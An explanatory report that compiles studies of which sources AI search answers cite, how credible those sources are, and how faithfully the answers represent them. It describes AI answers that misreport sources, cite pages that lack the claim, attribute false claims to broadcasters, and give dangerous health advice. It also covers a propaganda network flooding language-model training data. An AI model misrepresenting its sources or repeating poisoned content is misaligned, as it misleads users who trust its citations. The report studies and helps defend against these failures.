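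The citations were less concentrated than ordinary results. The five most cited sites received 20% of all citations, while the five most common sites on the first page of ordinary results supplied 47% of the links there. YouTube received the most citations (5.5%), followed by Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook and Instagram (3.7% each) and *USA Today* (2.8%). Reddit received 0.9%.

Health answers rely more on official sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in mid-September 2026 and compared each overview's citations with the top five ordinary results:

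| Site | Share of overview citations | Share of top five results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| UK National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The overviews cited famous hospitals less and commercial health publishers more, and they cited only 44% of the top five results. Part of the difference may arise because overviews that cited anything cited 8.5 pages on average, so they had to go beyond the top five, and famous hospitals may be scarcer among lower-ranked results. A comparison with the top eight or nine results would be fairer. The table also leaves out videos, and Agnoli and colleagues could not retrieve most Reddit threads.

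YouTube ranked first in Xu and colleagues' audit, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that prestige decides what AI search cites. YouTube is popular, but few people would call it a prestigious source of facts. A link to it may lead to a hospital's lecture or a stranger's opinion, and counting citations by site does not distinguish the two. Popularity could still help a site get cited, since links count towards its search ranking.

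Reddit's share of citations depends heavily on the questions. It was minor in Xu and colleagues' audit, where half of the searches were about sport, but *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) ranks Reddit first among the sources cited by Google's AI. Google has encouraged this kind of source. Budaraju (2026), a Google vice president, writes in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI answers should connect people with "authentic voices", and PPC Land (2026) reports that Google's changes include showing first-hand views from public discussions.

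A site's share of citations can also differ from how much it contributes to the answers. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of five systems on 11,000 real queries. Wikipedia was the most cited site, and it contributed more to the answers than its share of citations would suggest. Social media contributed less than its share to Google's AI Overviews. If this holds more widely, citation counts overstate Reddit's influence and understate Wikipedia's.

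Ownership may also affect which sources AI search cites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot Gemini on 11,500 queries. According to *User First Intelligence*, the average overlap was below 0.2 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared sources by the total number of different sources in both sets. Two sets of ten that share three sources would score 3/17, or 0.18. The AI products favoured content that Google owns, such as YouTube. In China, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found that Baidu's assistant Wenxin took 20% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform. A company may have good technical reasons to cite its own platforms, but its ownership of a site is not evidence that the pages are accurate.

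Some of the cited pages were written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *User First Intelligence*, a detection tool judged about 16% of the distinct sources they cited to be AI-generated. Such tools sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing, and vice versa. A page written by a model can be correct, but it adds no independent support if it only repeats other pages.

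### How the sources compare with ordinary results

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited sites for credibility from 0 to 1. The scores combine several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The ratings apply to whole sites, so they partly measure reputation.

Whether AI Overviews use more credible sources depends on how many ordinary results enter the comparison:

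| Ordinary results compared | Their average score | Overviews' average score |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| Top three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Top five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| Top ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The first few search results come from slightly more credible sites than those an overview cites. Overviews still cite more credible sites than the full results page links to, mainly because half of the page's links lead to social media and video platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations.

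The averages cover only citations and links to sites that had a score, about 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of ordinary search links. A different measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from its links to other news sites, showed no clear difference. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad categories, found that AI Overviews used less credible sources than ordinary search. Because these results conflict, they don't establish that either kind of search is clearly better sourced.

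Almost 30% of the sites that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. These sites scored slightly higher than the cited sites that did appear there (0.757 compared with 0.724), so at least by this measure, the model's extra searches did not add worse publishers.

According to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*, Google's AI answers now put a "Preferred" label on publishers the user has chosen, and more search results carry a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting that others often refer to. The "Highly Cited" label could help readers find the original reporter, but frequent references can also spread an error.

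### Three ways to get an answer wrong

An AI search answer can fail because its source is wrong, because the model misreports a good source, or because the cited page does not contain the claim. Giving more weight to reputable sources directly addresses only the first problem.

| Failure | Example | Would a more reputable source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | An overview repeats an anonymous post's false dosage (invented example) | Probably |
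| Misreported source | An overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the source described a loop around it without entering orbit | Not by itself |
| Unsupported citation | An overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, but no cited page mentioned AXS | Not by itself |

Xu and colleagues found the last two examples when they split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. They found support for 89% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. The researchers did not read social media or video pages, which may have supported some of the remaining claims. Even if those pages supported every claim they could have, about 5% of all claims would still lack support.

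These figures measure how faithfully the overviews represent their sources, not how accurate the overviews are. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a supported one may be false if the source is wrong.

A reader who sees only the summary can't detect any of the three failures. In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to open the links. Yet a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

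### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI answers about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

Sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems. The report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, while *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives 20% for major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The sourcing figure covers missing and misleading attributions, so it doesn't mean that 31% of answers relied on poor publishers. In some cases an assistant attributed a false claim to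 a broadcaster that had never made it, which lent the broadcaster's credibility to the error.

Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three products were each below 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Most of the sourcing problems therefore came from how Gemini handled its references in 2025, and later versions may differ.

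The answers had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of the answers in that study had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later one. The 37% is lower than the overall 45%, so it presumably covers only the answers the BBC assessed. The broadcasters may have judged strictly because these products compete with them for readers, but that would not explain the large gap between Gemini and the others.

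### Health answers

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. For example, an answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose eight for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one. A language model marked the answers. In a check on earlier answers, it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

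AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. On a general criterion, 93% of overviews contained no factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 22% of overviews made at least one such claim.

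Other researchers have found similar gaps. Agnoli and colleagues describe an audit of baby care and pregnancy questions in which most AI Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. They also cite a *BMJ Open* study that rated nearly half of chatbots' answers to common health questions as misleading or incomplete. Overviews did better on emergencies, with 95% advising people to seek care with appropriate urgency.

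Many citations did not support the text beside them. Another program compared the statements with their cited pages and found that the pages supported 47% of them. The program tended to be too strict, and after correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate the true figure at 57%, with a range of 45% to 69%. When one parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

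This result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that cited pages supported 95% of health claims. One reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to the claim being checked. An overview with good sources but misplaced links would pass only the first test. Xu and colleagues also checked only 74 health overviews, mostly for shorter searches, and used different software.

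### Does a reputable source make the answer right?

Agnoli and colleagues came close to testing this report's main question. They scored each cited page on two standard checklists for health websites, then compared the average score of the pages each overview cited with the overview's own scores for accuracy and completeness.

One checklist, adapted from the HONcode certification scheme, gives a point if a page has a qualified author or an official or academic publisher, and another if the page is presented as a supplement to seeing a doctor. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the overviews' marks, so they account for about 1% of the variation. The other, from the medical journal *JAMA*, covers named authors, references, disclosures and dates, and its scores had a correlation of −0.05. These signs of a page's standing therefore gave almost no indication of the quality of an overview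 that cited it.

How well the cited pages supported an overview didn't predict its score either, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations 39%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or write first and look for matching links afterwards. In either case, the quality of the links would have little effect on the answer.

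A simple formula shows why. Let f be the share of claims that the model takes from its sources, s the accuracy of those sources, and u the accuracy of the claims that come from elsewhere:

answer accuracy = f × s + (1 − f) × u

Better sources can make an AI search answer more accurate only to the extent that the model uses them. If sources improve from 85% to 95% accurate, an answer that takes 90% of its claims from them becomes 9 percentage points more accurate, while an answer that takes only 20% from them gains 2 points.

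The true relation could be stronger than 0.10 for several reasons. Google's ranking had already filtered the cited pages, which narrows their range, and averaging over several pages narrows it further. The checklists are also rough, and the software that scored them agreed with people on 84% of judgements. Hard questions might lead to both more academic sources and lower marks, which would hide any benefit from those sources. A better experiment would give one model the same questions three times, once with pages from official publishers, once with pages from commercial ones and once with no pages, then compare the answers.

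Xu and colleagues also conclude that the credibility of an answer's sources is largely independent of how faithfully its claims reflect them. This is plausible, since a model can misread a government page as easily as a blog.

### Propaganda built for chatbots

Deliberate deception gives search companies a better reason to favour established publishers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that Pravda, a Russian network of websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's apparent aim was to flood the training data of language models rather than to attract human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

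In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

A system that counted pages would be easy to manipulate. Suppose 150 of the network's sites carry a false story and three newspapers contradict it. By Goldman's reasoning, the 150 copies provide no more evidence than one witness, but models tend to give repeated claims more weight. A ranking that favours established publishers would put the newspapers first, even though neither the search engine nor the model had checked the story.

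In "LLMs grooming or data voids?", published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) questioned how often such manipulation succeeds. Across the four chatbots they tested, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers on obscure topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, and the researchers attributed them to this lack of coverage rather than to successful manipulation.

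The two studies' results differ partly because they asked different questions. NewsGuard used only stories from the network, and some of its prompts were leading or openly asked for misinformation. Its figure is a reasonable warning about what a determined user can get a chatbot to repeat, while the other study's lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Both studies were small and used chatbots from 2025.

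If gaps in coverage are the main cause, ranking by authority can't solve the problem alone, because when every available page is bad, a bad page still ranks first. The system also needs to decline to answer when no page meets a minimum standard. Google calls these gaps "data voids" and said in 2025 that it had taken steps to stop AI Overviews from appearing for such searches. Reliable publishers can help by covering false stories early, before the network's pages are the only ones available.

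Propaganda can also gain credibility when a more trusted source links to it. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda found in search results, cites a 2025 investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab that found links to the Pravda network on Wikipedia. A model that relies on Wikipedia might then repeat a claim from the network without retrieving any of the network's own pages.

TildeOpen's developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data, along with sites on public lists of known disinformation sources. This approach is narrower than ranking by prestige because it blocks particular publishers without favoring a famous newspaper over an honest hobbyist. However, it depends on officials and list-makers judging those publishers correctly, and a blocked network can register new addresses.
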